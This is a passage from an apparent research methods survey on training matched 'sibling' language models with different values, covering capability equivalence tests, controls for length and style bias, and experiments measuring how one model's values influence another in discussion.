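where *k* is the number of seeds. The number *t* replaces 1.645 because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It is 1.895 for eight seeds and 2.920 for three. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval extends 1.0 point in each direction with eight seeds, 2.5 with three and 6.7 with two. With one seed there is no way to calculate it.

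Five of the six comparisons passed at the main margin of ±2, which Manzoni had fixed beforehand. OLMoE on Spider failed because its runs varied too much, although the average difference was only 0.3 points. Qwen on HellaSwag had a highly significant difference of 0.73 points, but it was still within a margin of ±1. The paper also reports results for margins of ±1 and ±3, which helps readers who need a stricter or looser standard. One of these results looks wrong, because an appendix lists OLMoE as matched at ±1 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, but the interval in the main results implies a 90% range of about −1.2 to 1.0.

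Testing one trained sibling three times would give little information about uncertainty, because it can't show how a second training run would turn out. Repeated runs had a similar weakness in *The Deterministic Horizon*, where Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging models to reason for longer helped them solve puzzles. They ran each model three times with and without the encouragement and found the scores equivalent at ±5 points. But they had set the temperature to 0, so the runs differed only through small irregularities in the computing and gave little information about uncertainty. They also couldn't run a paired test, because they had results for 5,000 puzzles in each condition but hadn't linked the two results for each puzzle. They say the equivalence should be treated as suggestive, and their margin was as large as the effect they wanted to rule out.

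Suppose a researcher trains eight pairs of siblings, using the same seed for both members of each pair. If the consequentialist sibling is 2 points ahead in nearly every pair, that suggests its value training affects capability. Suppose instead that the gaps are 3, −2, 1, −3, 2, −1, 2 and −2. Their average is zero, with a 90% interval of ±1.5 points, so the two specifications produce equally capable models on average at a margin of ±2. But a researcher who had trained only the first pair would have found the consequentialist 3 points ahead, and one who had trained only the fourth would have found it 3 points behind.

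Two siblings can differ in capability even when the consequentialists and deontologists are equal on average, so each pair used in an influence experiment still needs its own question-by-question test. Using several pairs is safer than using one, because chance advantages will favour the consequentialist in some pairs and the deontologist in others. If the budget allows only one or two pairs, the researcher can choose those with the closest scores, then test them again on new questions, as with checkpoints chosen for equal firmness.

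## Matching length and style

Two sibling models can be equally capable and still write so differently that a partner responds to how they write instead of to their values. Editing the training text can remove much of this difference. But some features of style express the values themselves, and removing them weakens the contrast the pair was built to provide.

### Five properties of style

| Property | What it is | Can it go without the value? |
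|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How many words a model uses to make a given point | Usually |
| Tone | The attitude its wording conveys, such as warmth or irony | Usually, except where comfort is the help someone needs |
| Hedging | Words that qualify a claim, such as "might" or "it depends" | Yes if the value concerns what to do, no if it concerns admitting doubt |
| Confidence | How sure the model says or implies it is | As for hedging |
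| Formatting | Headings, lists, bold text and paragraph breaks | Almost always |

These properties often change together, but they are separate. A model can claim to be 95% sure in a sentence full of qualifications, or state a guess flatly. An answer can also be long without being verbose if it makes more points, as when a sibling's values require it to mention everyone a decision affects.

### Caution without hedging, care without warmth

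Suppose one sibling puts great weight on avoiding irreversible harm, and a town asks it whether to demolish an old dam this year. It could answer "It might perhaps be worth considering a delay, though there are many perspectives" or "Wait a year and survey the riverbed first." Both answers recommend the cautious option, but only the first hedges. A researcher can therefore ask the teacher to write the cautious character's recommendations and the bolder character's in equally plain statements.

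This doesn't work if the value is humility about one's own knowledge, because the sibling acts on that value by hedging. The researcher then has to accept the difference in hedging as part of the value contrast and say so when reporting the results. It helps to check first that the hedging comes from the value. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a subordinate sibling that hedged heavily, but versions trained on other prompts with the same constitution hardly hedged.

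Care and warmth are harder to separate. If a user has found a lump and wants to wait until after a holiday, "See a doctor this week, before you travel" is caring advice in a brisk tone. A warm version would add sympathy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that training a model to sound warm also changes the content of its answers. The researchers rewrote the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on the result. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

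The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, with the same settings. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning in general did not explain the warm models' errors. General capability was also preserved, except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU for the smallest model. A warm sibling might therefore accept a partner's incorrect claim because it was trained to sound warm, and an experimenter could mistake this for the influence of the partner's values.

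Training the caring sibling on brisk answers would reduce this risk on some prompts but not all. When a grieving person wants only company, a brisk reply isn't caring. Such prompts are best left out of both the training set and the experiment.

### How siblings come to write differently

If the candid and kind answers differ in average length, training on mirrored preference pairs makes the siblings' answers differ in length too. The DPO margin adds up log probabilities over every token of an answer, including the one that ends it. If the candid answers average 200 tokens and the kind ones 120, the candid sibling learns to stop later and the kind sibling sooner. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise notes that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity whenever the chosen answers are systematically longer. Because the siblings move in opposite directions, they can end up further from each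 other than either is from the base model.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, by 2024, researchers had found that learned rewards tend to rise with length and that preference-trained models become wordy. The effect is still large. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by human annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. The models' answers were about 300 tokens long before training, and DPO on this data lengthened them by 96 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 68 for Llama 3.1 8B.

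The annotators liked Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, as much as they liked longer responses, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used it. Two equally strong patterns in the training data can therefore have very different effects, so a researcher needs to measure style in the trained siblings as well as in the training text.

The teacher is the other main source of differences. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to identify which of two models had written an answer. The classifier was right 98.9% of the time for two copies of the pretrained-only Qwen 2.5 7B, one fine-tuned on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. Fine-tuning Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Style depends much more on the fine-tuning text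 than on the base model, so sharing a base does little to match style.

A single teacher playing two characters probably produces something in between, depending on how different the characters are. Maiya and colleagues intended their constitutions to change manner more than content. In their example, a user asked where to buy steroids, and every character declined to help. But the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone, and the sarcastic one suggested the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

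### Judges that favour length

Length can also distort measurements of values and arguments when a model is the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of this bias varies by judge. Three of its five judges, including Llama, preferred answers padded with filler to the shorter versions, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter versions, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was the only complete one, all five usually chose it, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00.

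Reward models vary in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. A model based on DeBERTa, an older architecture, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models did better with concise solutions. One based on Llama scored 81.2% on these and 56.2% on verbose ones. A researcher correcting for length therefore can't assume that every judge gives long answers higher scores. A safer approach is to test the judge first on padded and unpadded versions of the same answer and see which it scores higher.

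### Writing both answers to one template

The simplest control is to give the teacher the same layout and length range for both characters. For example, every answer could be two paragraphs totaling 120 to 150 words, with no lists and with the recommendation in the first sentence. The average lengths still need checking, because the candid answers could cluster near 150 words and the kind ones near 120.

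A template removes only the differences that its instructions cover. Sun and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and their classifier still identified the right model 93.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% without that instruction and 25% by chance. When they asked for plain text with no formatting, its accuracy was 91.4%. These models came from different companies, so models that share a base should be harder to tell apart, but differences in word choice will remain in either case.

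Both siblings learn the template along with their values, which may make their conversation stilted. A tight length limit can also keep an answer from fully expressing the value. A kind answer to a nervous novelist may need room for both encouragement and criticism, and a teacher limited to 100 words might drop the criticism.

### Matching the pairs on length

A researcher who already has the answers can instead keep only the pairs whose answers are about equally long. Strict matching can discard nearly all the data. For example, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared how a small Qwen model represents mathematics problems and factual questions. In the first version, the problems were so much longer that token count alone identified the type of prompt about 96.5% of the time. Pairing each problem with a question of nearly identical length left only 20 examples.

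Nabi then added two more datasets and matched the two groups overall, using length bins ten tokens wide. This left 400 examples from a pool of 97,477. Length alone now identified the type 64.8% of the time, so some difference in length remained. A classifier that used only vocabulary still reached 96.0%. The study matched prompts rather than preference pairs, but stricter matching leaves fewer examples in both cases.

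The researcher can bin mirrored pairs by the difference in length between their two answers. For every pair in which the candid answer is 30 to 40 tokens longer, the researcher keeps one in which the kind answer is 30 to 40 tokens longer, and discards the unmatched pairs. The answers within a pair still differ in length, but the differences cancel out on average, so neither sibling learns to write more.

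The main drawback, apart from lost data, is that the remaining pairs may be unusual. If candid answers are normally longer than kind ones, the pairs with short candid answers will often be those where there was little to criticise. The siblings would then train mostly on the mildest conflicts between their values.

### Rewriting both sides in one style

A single model can also rewrite all the answers. This keeps every pair, and there is good evidence that it makes writing more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had three language models polish human-written texts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning mostly survived, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing changes style more than content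 and moves a text towards the paraphrasing model's own style.

But a classifier can still tell which model wrote an answer. After one model had paraphrased the answers of all four instruction-tuned models, Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the source with 92.2% accuracy. Reducing each answer to a one-paragraph summary lowered accuracy to 57.5%, still more than twice chance. A paraphrase keeps the original's choice of points and examples, which also differ between models.

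The rewriter may change the values an answer expresses. A model trained to be a pleasant assistant could easily turn "Not yet" into "You're nearly there", making the candid answer more like the kind one. Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting strengthened some of the cues to an author's personal traits and weakened others. After rewriting, judges who don't know which character wrote an answer should therefore check that it still fits its specification.

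The same rewriter could also rewrite each message between the siblings during the experiment, before the partner reads it. All the messages would then be in the same style, but the experiment would measure the influence of the rewritten arguments, which may be better or worse than the siblings' own.

### Penalising length during training

Several remedies from 2024 change the DPO loss instead of the data. R-DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two answers. SamPO counts an equal number of tokens from each, because longer answers otherwise have a disproportionate effect on the weights. LD-DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one (*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2025). SimPO uses the average log probability per token instead of the total.

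BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, changes the loss to

loss = −log *σ*(*βm* + *θ*Δ)

where Δ is 1 if only the chosen answer is long, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. Training learns the number *θ* along with the weights. When the annotators tend to prefer long answers, *θ* becomes positive and accounts for part of each such choice, so the pair teaches the model less. The researchers compared the methods on MultiPref, with R-DPO at a quarter of its published strength.

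| Method | Answer length, Qwen 0.5B | Answer length, Llama 8B | Length gap, Qwen | Length gap, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 344 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Lengths are in tokens. The gap is how much better the model predicts the annotators' choices when the answers differ in length than when they don't. R-DPO shortened answers the most, but its negative gap suggests that the model had come to prefer short ones. SamPO made answers longer than plain DPO did. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) repeated DPO over several rounds and found that R-DPO shortened answers by only about 6% and a simple length penalty by about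 1%. The result therefore also depends on the training setup.

BA-DPO suits siblings in one respect, because by default it is designed to keep the reference model's rate of long answers, and siblings share a reference model. But it can fail on mirrored pairs. If the candid answer is longer in every pair with a clear difference, *θ* can grow without limit and account for all of those choices, so the sibling learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs some pairs in which the candid answer is shorter. Ferrara and colleagues also prove that preference labels can't show whether annotators share a bias towards length or whether length makes the answers better. A researcher building siblings likewise has to decide whether length is part of candour.

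Penalising one property can also change another. Lamparth and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a penalty for every token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A penalty on length discourages hedging because qualifications take up words.

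Penalising only the wordier sibling could therefore produce a pair that matches in length but not in confidence or accuracy. The usual multiple-choice test might not reveal this, since the model's MMLU score didn't change. Penalising both siblings equally keeps the procedure the same but may leave the gap in length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

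### Adjusting for length afterwards

If the trained siblings' answers still differ in length, the researcher can control for length in the statistical analysis. Ibrahim and colleagues did this because their warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, with an average of 734 characters compared with 877. The adjustment reduced the effect of warmth training on errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so the shorter answers explained little of the effect.

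Adjusting for length is easy and discards no data, but it can hide a real effect. Suppose a sibling that values everyone's interests changes its partner's answer in 30% of conversations, and a more selfish sibling does so in 20%. The first sibling's messages are 100 words longer, and each extra 100 words raises the rate by 8 percentage points. Adjustment then reduces the gap from 10 points to 2.

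If the first sibling is wordier because of an accident of training, 2 points is the better estimate of the effect of its values. But if it writes more because it mentions people whom the other ignores, its values cause the extra length, and that length is part of how they influence the partner. The total effect of its values is then 10 points, and the 2-point estimate leaves out the part that comes through length.

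A model's values can plausibly affect the length of its responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Adjusted for model and prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A sibling that tends to agree with users may need fewer words.

The statistics can't show whether a difference in length is an accident of training or a consequence of values, so it makes sense to report the gap in influence both with and without adjustment for length. A neutral sibling helps separate the two explanations. If another sibling writes as much as the neutral one on prompts that don't involve values but writes more when values conflict, the extra length probably comes from its values. Adjustment also requires the siblings' message lengths to overlap. If one sibling's shortest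 message is longer than the other's longest, the result depends entirely on the assumed relationship between length and influence.

### Training a classifier to tell the siblings apart

Researchers can use a classifier to look for any differences they didn't think to measure with word counts and formatting rates. They can adapt the fine-tuned version of ModernBERT (a small model for classifying text) that Maiya and colleagues used to recognise their characters.

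For a matched pair, the researcher can train such a classifier on answers to prompts with no value content, such as how a bicycle's gears work, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. The researcher now wants the classifier to fail, since accuracy of about 50% means the siblings write alike on such prompts. With one answer from each sibling to each of 500 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% would have a 90% interval of roughly 49% to 55%. The researcher can compare that interval with a margin set beforehand, as for capability.

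A weak classifier would also fail to tell the siblings apart, so the check needs comparisons. Sun and colleagues' classifier kept improving until it had about 10,000 training examples, which suggests that a few hundred answers are too few. The researcher can confirm that the classifier works by testing it on a pair with a small known difference, such as one sibling with and without an instruction to be slightly more formal. Comparing two training runs of the same specification shows how much siblings differ by chance.

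If the classifier succeeds, simpler versions can help show why. One could be given only the length of each answer, another only the formatting, and a third the words in random order. When Sun and colleagues replaced everything except the formatting with a placeholder, their classifier still identified the right instruction-tuned model 77.7% of the time. It was right 88.9% of the time when they instead shuffled the words and removed the punctuation. If a classifier can tell the models apart by formatting alone, a template would easily remove that difference.

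High classifier accuracy doesn't always matter. If one sibling starts most answers with "Certainly", the classifier will quickly learn this, though the habit may have no effect on a partner. The classifier may also detect a difference in values, even on a neutral prompt. A caring sibling might end a recipe with a warning about the hot pan, and the classifier can't separate this from a difference in style.

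The more serious weakness is that siblings can write alike on neutral topics but differently on moral questions, which are the ones the experiment uses. One sibling might hedge only on those, for example. Running the classifier on moral questions wouldn't help, because it could tell the siblings apart by their values rather than their style. The researcher has to measure particular features of those answers, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence.

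Linguists have a broader set of measures. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compared 16 models on six dimensions that Douglas Biber derived from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One dimension separates openly persuasive writing from neutral exposition, and another, involved, conversational prose from informational prose. The study judged each model's shift against the variation between two halves of the same human text. For siblings, the equivalent baseline is the difference between two training runs of one specification. A sibling's score for persuasive writing may still partly reflect its values, since a model that gives more weight to an outcome has more reason to argue for it.

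## What a matched pair can show about influence

In a pairing experiment, the researcher asks each sibling a question alone, lets the two discuss it, and then asks each again in private. Suppose they rate how acceptable it is to break a promise in order to help more people, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the discussion, the deontological sibling has moved 12 points towards the consequentialist, and the consequentialist has moved 4 points towards the deontologist. The net shift of 8 points in the consequentialist's favour does not by itself show that consequentialist values are more persuasive.

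### The confounding argument

The main argument against this conclusion has two premises:

1. The siblings differ in capability.
2. More capable models change their partners' answers more, or their own answers less.

If both are true, the deontological sibling may have moved further because it was less capable, and it might have moved just as far if the two had swapped values. Values may still have had an effect, but an unequal shift isn't enough evidence of one.

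A researcher can never completely rule out a difference in capability, because an equivalence test shows only that the gap is smaller than a margin. Whether a small gap matters depends on how strongly capability affects influence.

### Whether capability affects influence

There is stronger evidence that capability affects how well a model resists persuasion than how well it persuades. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade each other in pairs, some with their reasoning stage switched on or off. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a wrong option after the listener had answered correctly. Listeners with lower mathematics scores were persuaded more often, but the persuader's mathematics score made little difference. Listeners were also persuaded less often when they reasoned before answering, by 3.4 percentage points on average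 when the persuader sent only its argument and by 10.4 when it also sent its reasoning.

An older study, *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar pattern in moral dilemmas. The models differed far more in how easily they gave way than in how well they persuaded. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, two small models, together changed their decision in almost half of the ambiguous scenarios. Persuasion hardly worked in scenarios with a clear answer. An experiment on value conflicts uses ambiguous scenarios, so a difference in resistance could easily affect its result.

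Even capable models can be argued out of correct answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B were easier to persuade, but GPT-4o, the best of the nine models tested, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases after three turns of misleading arguments. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the most effective persuaders, the small models Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini, were also among the easiest to persuade, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed its beliefs and was only an average persuader. If siblings followed this pattern, the more persuasive one would also be easier to persuade, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the net shift.

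Studies disagree about whether more capable models persuade better. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o shifted listeners significantly more than other models did, whether they had one round or three. The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave reliable scores was only 0.25. Most tests of honest argument ranked the models roughly by general capability, but two of the three manipulation tests didn't.

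Refusals were part of the reason the tests disagreed, because the study scored each refused attempt as zero. Models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of the nine tests and last on another. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores combine ability with willingness, so a researcher who uses such a test to match siblings should count refusals separately.

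Length can matter as much as the quality of the reasoning. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time when they sent only their argument and 65.8% when they added their reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion gave 70.9%. Content still mattered, because reasoning taken from a different model lowered the rate to 32.4%. Sibling models therefore need to match in the length of their messages as well as in capability.

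All of these studies compared models from different companies or of very different sizes, and such models also differ in training and style. The results make it plausible that capability affects influence, especially through resistance, but a researcher can't use them to estimate how much a two-point gap between siblings would matter.

### How large a gap the experiment can tolerate

Suppose each point of difference in capability adds 1.5 points to the net shift. A pair matched to within 5 points could then have a net shift of 7.5 points from capability alone. That is nearly all of the 8 points in the example, so a margin of ±5 is too loose for this experiment.

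More generally, let *N* be the net shift, *k* the shift that each point of capability gap adds, and *M* the smallest shift that must remain after allowing for capability. The margin *δ* must then satisfy

*δ* ≤ (*N* − *M*) / *k*

If at least 6 of the 8 points must remain, the margin is (8 − 6) / 1.5, or about 1.3 points. If exactly one of the two siblings is right on 15% of the questions, an equivalence test with this margin needs about 7,200 questions, compared with about 500 for a margin of ±5 points.

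Both *N* and *k* are estimates, so it is safer to use their least favourable plausible values. If the true net shift could be as low as 5 and *k* as high as 2, a gap of 2.5 points could explain the whole shift. The researcher also has to choose the margin before knowing the net shift. One solution is to replace *N* with the smallest net shift the experiment is designed to detect.

The value of 1.5 is invented, and the studies above don't provide a real one. A researcher could estimate *k* by weakening a copy of one sibling, for instance by storing its weights less precisely. If the weakened consequentialist scores 4 points lower on the capability tests, and its net shift against the same partner falls by 6 points, *k* is 1.5. This works only if weakening the copy doesn't change its values, firmness or style, which the researcher would need to check.

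Another approach is to train several pairs with different random seeds and plot each pair's net shift against its capability gap. Suppose the net shift is about 11 points in pairs where the consequentialist is 3 points more capable and about 5 points in pairs where it is 3 points less capable. A line through these points predicts that equally capable siblings would still have a net shift of about 8 points. With only a few pairs, this estimate will be rough.

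Both calculations depend on which capability the researcher measures. A gap in school mathematics may have little effect on winning a moral argument, but a small gap in the ability to spot a bad argument may have a large effect.

### The conversations a pair needs

Models can change their answers in any discussion, so even if capability matches perfectly, each sibling needs to talk to a copy of itself and to a neutral sibling as well as to its rival. In the invented results below, the deontological sibling starts at 25 on the 100-point scale, the neutral sibling at 60 and the consequentialist at 85. A positive number means the listener became more willing to break the promise.

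| Listener | With its own copy | With the neutral sibling | With its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | +5 | +9 | +12 |
| Consequentialist | +3 | 0 | −4 |

The deontological sibling moves 5 points even when its partner shares its values. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* found this kind of effect from group discussion alone. Subtracting those 5 points leaves 7 that the rival may have caused. The consequentialist would have risen by 3 points with its own copy but fell by 4 with its rival, which is also a difference of 7. The two siblings therefore had equal influence, and the net shift of 8 came entirely from a general drift towards breaking promises. A stricter capability match wouldn't have revealed this.

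The subtraction assumes that the drift is the same with every partner. It might not be, since two copies that already agree have less to discuss. A conversation with the neutral sibling, which has a different view but neither trained value, gives a second comparison. But the neutral sibling starts much closer to the consequentialist, so the 9-point shift it causes in the deontological sibling isn't surprising.

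The neutral sibling is also useful as a listener. When the rivals talk to each other, the deontological sibling may change its position because its partner persuades well or because it gives way easily. If the neutral sibling listens to each rival in turn, its own resistance is the same both times, so a difference in how far it moves comes from the speakers. The researcher should also allow for the neutral sibling's starting point, which leaves 40 points of room to move up and 60 to move down.

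Speaking order can also have a large effect, as it did in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude. Each sibling therefore needs to speak first in half of each pairing's conversations. Reporting the two orders separately would help, because an average could hide a complete reversal.

The researcher can also swap the positions the siblings defend. In half the conversations, the consequentialist argues for keeping the promise and the deontologist argues for splitting the dose. If a neutral listener moves towards splitting the dose whichever sibling recommends it, the argument itself is probably persuasive. If the listener moves towards whatever the consequentialist recommends, that sibling's skill or style is the more likely explanation. A sibling may argue badly for a position it rejects, so outside judges should check that it made a real attempt.

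Recording the listener's final answer also helps. Zhao and colleagues separately count the listeners that adopt the persuader's answer, those that keep their own, and those that choose a third answer or give no valid one. In the pharmacist's case, the deontological sibling might suggest that the pharmacist phone tomorrow's patient and ask to be released from the promise. The conversation would then have influenced the sibling without leading it to adopt its partner's view.

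### Cooperative agents among unmodified ones

The study closest to this design used training to instill values. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one cooperative agent could make a group more cooperative. They used a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each team of five discusses whether to cooperate with the other team and then votes. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The researchers made the cooperative agent, which they call a seed agent, by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on reasoning and persuasive dialogue from a larger model, Kimi-K2, which had argued for cooperation in thousands of games.

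Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds in scenarios the training hadn't used. With one seed agent and four unmodified ones, the rate was 62.2%. Part of this rise comes from the seed's own vote. When the researchers let seeds say how they would vote but not why, teams with one seed cooperated 38% of the time. Roughly 13 points of the 37-point rise therefore came from the seed's vote and recommendation, and 24 came from its arguments.

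The paper includes something like a neutral sibling, a Qwen3-14B fine-tuned in the same way on general reasoning problems. A team with one of these control agents cooperated 41% of the time, about 21 points less than a team with one cooperative seed. But adding more control agents didn't increase cooperation, and a team with five of them cooperated 31% of the time, compared with 95.6% for five cooperative seeds. The 41% may therefore be partly due to chance.

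The best evidence that influence followed the trained values comes from seeds that the researchers trained to argue for defection, using the same teacher and procedure as for the cooperative seeds. One of these seeds, placed among unmodified Llama 3.1 8B agents, reduced cooperation from 62% to 13%. One cooperative Qwen seed among the same kind of agents raised it from about 65% to 92%. A difference in capability between seeds and listeners can't explain why the two seeds pushed their groups in opposite directions. The uncooperative seed had the larger effect in percentage points, but cooperation had more room to fall than to rise, and each seed produced a little under 80% of the largest possible change.

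The researchers also compared the capability of the seed and the original Qwen3-14B. The two differed by one problem out of 1,319 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. On HumanEval, a programming test, both solved 83 of 164 problems, but each solved 13 that the other missed. The paired formula gives a 90% confidence interval of about ±5.1 percentage points for the difference, so even these identical scores would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of ±5 points.

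Neither test measures skill in argument, which is a more important gap. The researchers chose training data that showed persuasive reasoning, so the seed probably became more persuasive as well as more cooperative. General capability wasn't enough to produce the effect, since Kimi-K2 had less influence than the seed it had taught, even with a cooperative prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more influence than the seed when given such a prompt, but less without one.

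The paper's most striking figures, a trade success rate of 91.5% against 21.6%, come from Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. One population consisted entirely of trained agents and the other of unmodified ones. Because no unmodified agent ever met a trained one, these figures don't measure influence.

The researchers also ran mixed populations, where influence was much weaker. Without trained agents, trades between neutral, unmodified agents succeeded 34.8% of the time. The rate was 34.5% when trained agents made up a fifth of the population, 30.2% at two fifths and 38.2% at half. It rose clearly only in the late stage when half the agents were trained, reaching 55.3%, compared with 17.9% at the same stage without trained agents. The trained agents also started with altruistic beliefs in their prompts, so training wasn't the only source of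 their values.

### Measuring how easily a model gives way

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, gave agents their values by prompt. Five agents answered yes-or-no questions about a value such as detachment, some of them with a prompt to endorse or reject it strongly. The model being tested read their answers and then gave its own. A judge model scored each agent's support for the value from 0 to 10, and the researchers fitted the line

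*y* = *βx* + *c*

Here *x* is the average score of the five agents and *y* is the score of the model that read their answers. The slope *β* is the model's susceptibility. If *β* is 0.5, a 2-point rise in the agents' average raises the model's score by 1 point.

Averaged over 56 values, *β* was 0.605 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.562 for Qwen3-8B, 0.452 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.408 for GPT-4o and 0.325 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers didn't match these models for capability, so the differences could come from capability, post-training or something else. Size alone doesn't explain the order, because Gemma was more susceptible than the much smaller Qwen. Susceptibility also varied by value within one model, with slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28 for the three values that the study used to represent high, medium and low susceptibility. A sibling that is highly susceptible on one value may therefore be much less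 so on another.

The slope is useful for comparing siblings because it accounts for how extreme each partner is. In the invented table, the deontological sibling's partners start at 25, 60 and 85, and the sibling moves by 5, 9 and 12 points. The consequentialist sibling's partners start at 85, 60 and 25, and it moves by 3, 0 and −4. Each set of results lies close to a line with a slope of 0.12, so the two siblings are equally susceptible. The general drift affects the constant *c*, not the slope. With only three partners, the researcher would need many conversations with each to estimate the slope well.

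### Communities with different values

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how values affect whole communities. In its simulation, called CIVA, 25 agents work in shared factories and need resources each day to survive. They can send messages, give resources away or attack each other. All the agents are copies of GPT-4o, and a prompt emphasises or suppresses one of ten basic human values. When the prompts suppressed benevolence in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. When they suppressed tradition, the population grew briefly before levelling off.

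The agents share their weights, but this matches their capability only in a limited sense, as with any single model given two prompts, because a prompt can affect how well a model plans or reasons. The researchers acknowledge that prompting creates only temporary tendencies and that changing one value may change others.

Their main comparison is between communities in which every agent has the same prompt, so it can't show one set of values influencing another. They also varied the share of agents with each prompt. Suppressing benevolence in about a quarter of the agents was enough to abruptly change how well the population survived. But a hostile minority can shrink a community by attacking its members, without changing anyone's values. To measure influence, a researcher would have to track whether the other three quarters became less benevolent.

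### Unequal results from equal agents

A mathematical model shows that two equally capable agents can have unequal influence. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) describes two agents that take turns correcting a shared estimate. Each agent has a fixed goal and moves the estimate a small step towards it, by a rule that depends on the examples in its prompt. Both agents use the same kind of update and the same step size. Their goals are solutions to regression problems, so the agents don't have trained or prompted values in the usual sense.

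In one dimension with very small steps, the estimate settles at

(*λ*₁*g*₁ + *λ*₂*g*₂) / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the goals. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ measure how strongly each agent's examples correct errors in that direction. If the goals are 0 and 10 and the examples are equally strong, the estimate settles at 5. If the first agent's examples are three times as strong, it settles at 2.5, much closer to the first agent's goal. The distance between the goals is 10 in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the prompts.

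With several dimensions, an agent that knows its partner's goal and examples can choose its own examples so that it reaches its goal exactly and its partner doesn't. Cosentino and colleagues confirmed this with small trained transformers and with GPT-5-mini, but only on regression problems, and they don't claim that it explains open-ended discussions. Still, the result is a reason to check the prompts in a pairing experiment. If the consequentialist's prompt describes the two waiting patients in detail and the deontologist's barely mentions the promise, the prompts could produce a net shift even if the siblings are perfectly matched.

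### What a shared base changes

A shared base removes many differences between siblings, but it may also make their conversations unusual. Each sibling's text is probably familiar to the other, because both have changed only slightly from the same model, and a familiar style of argument might be easier to follow or more convincing. Researchers can measure this familiarity by comparing the average log probability per token that a sibling assigns to its partner's messages with the average it assigns to an unrelated model's messages.

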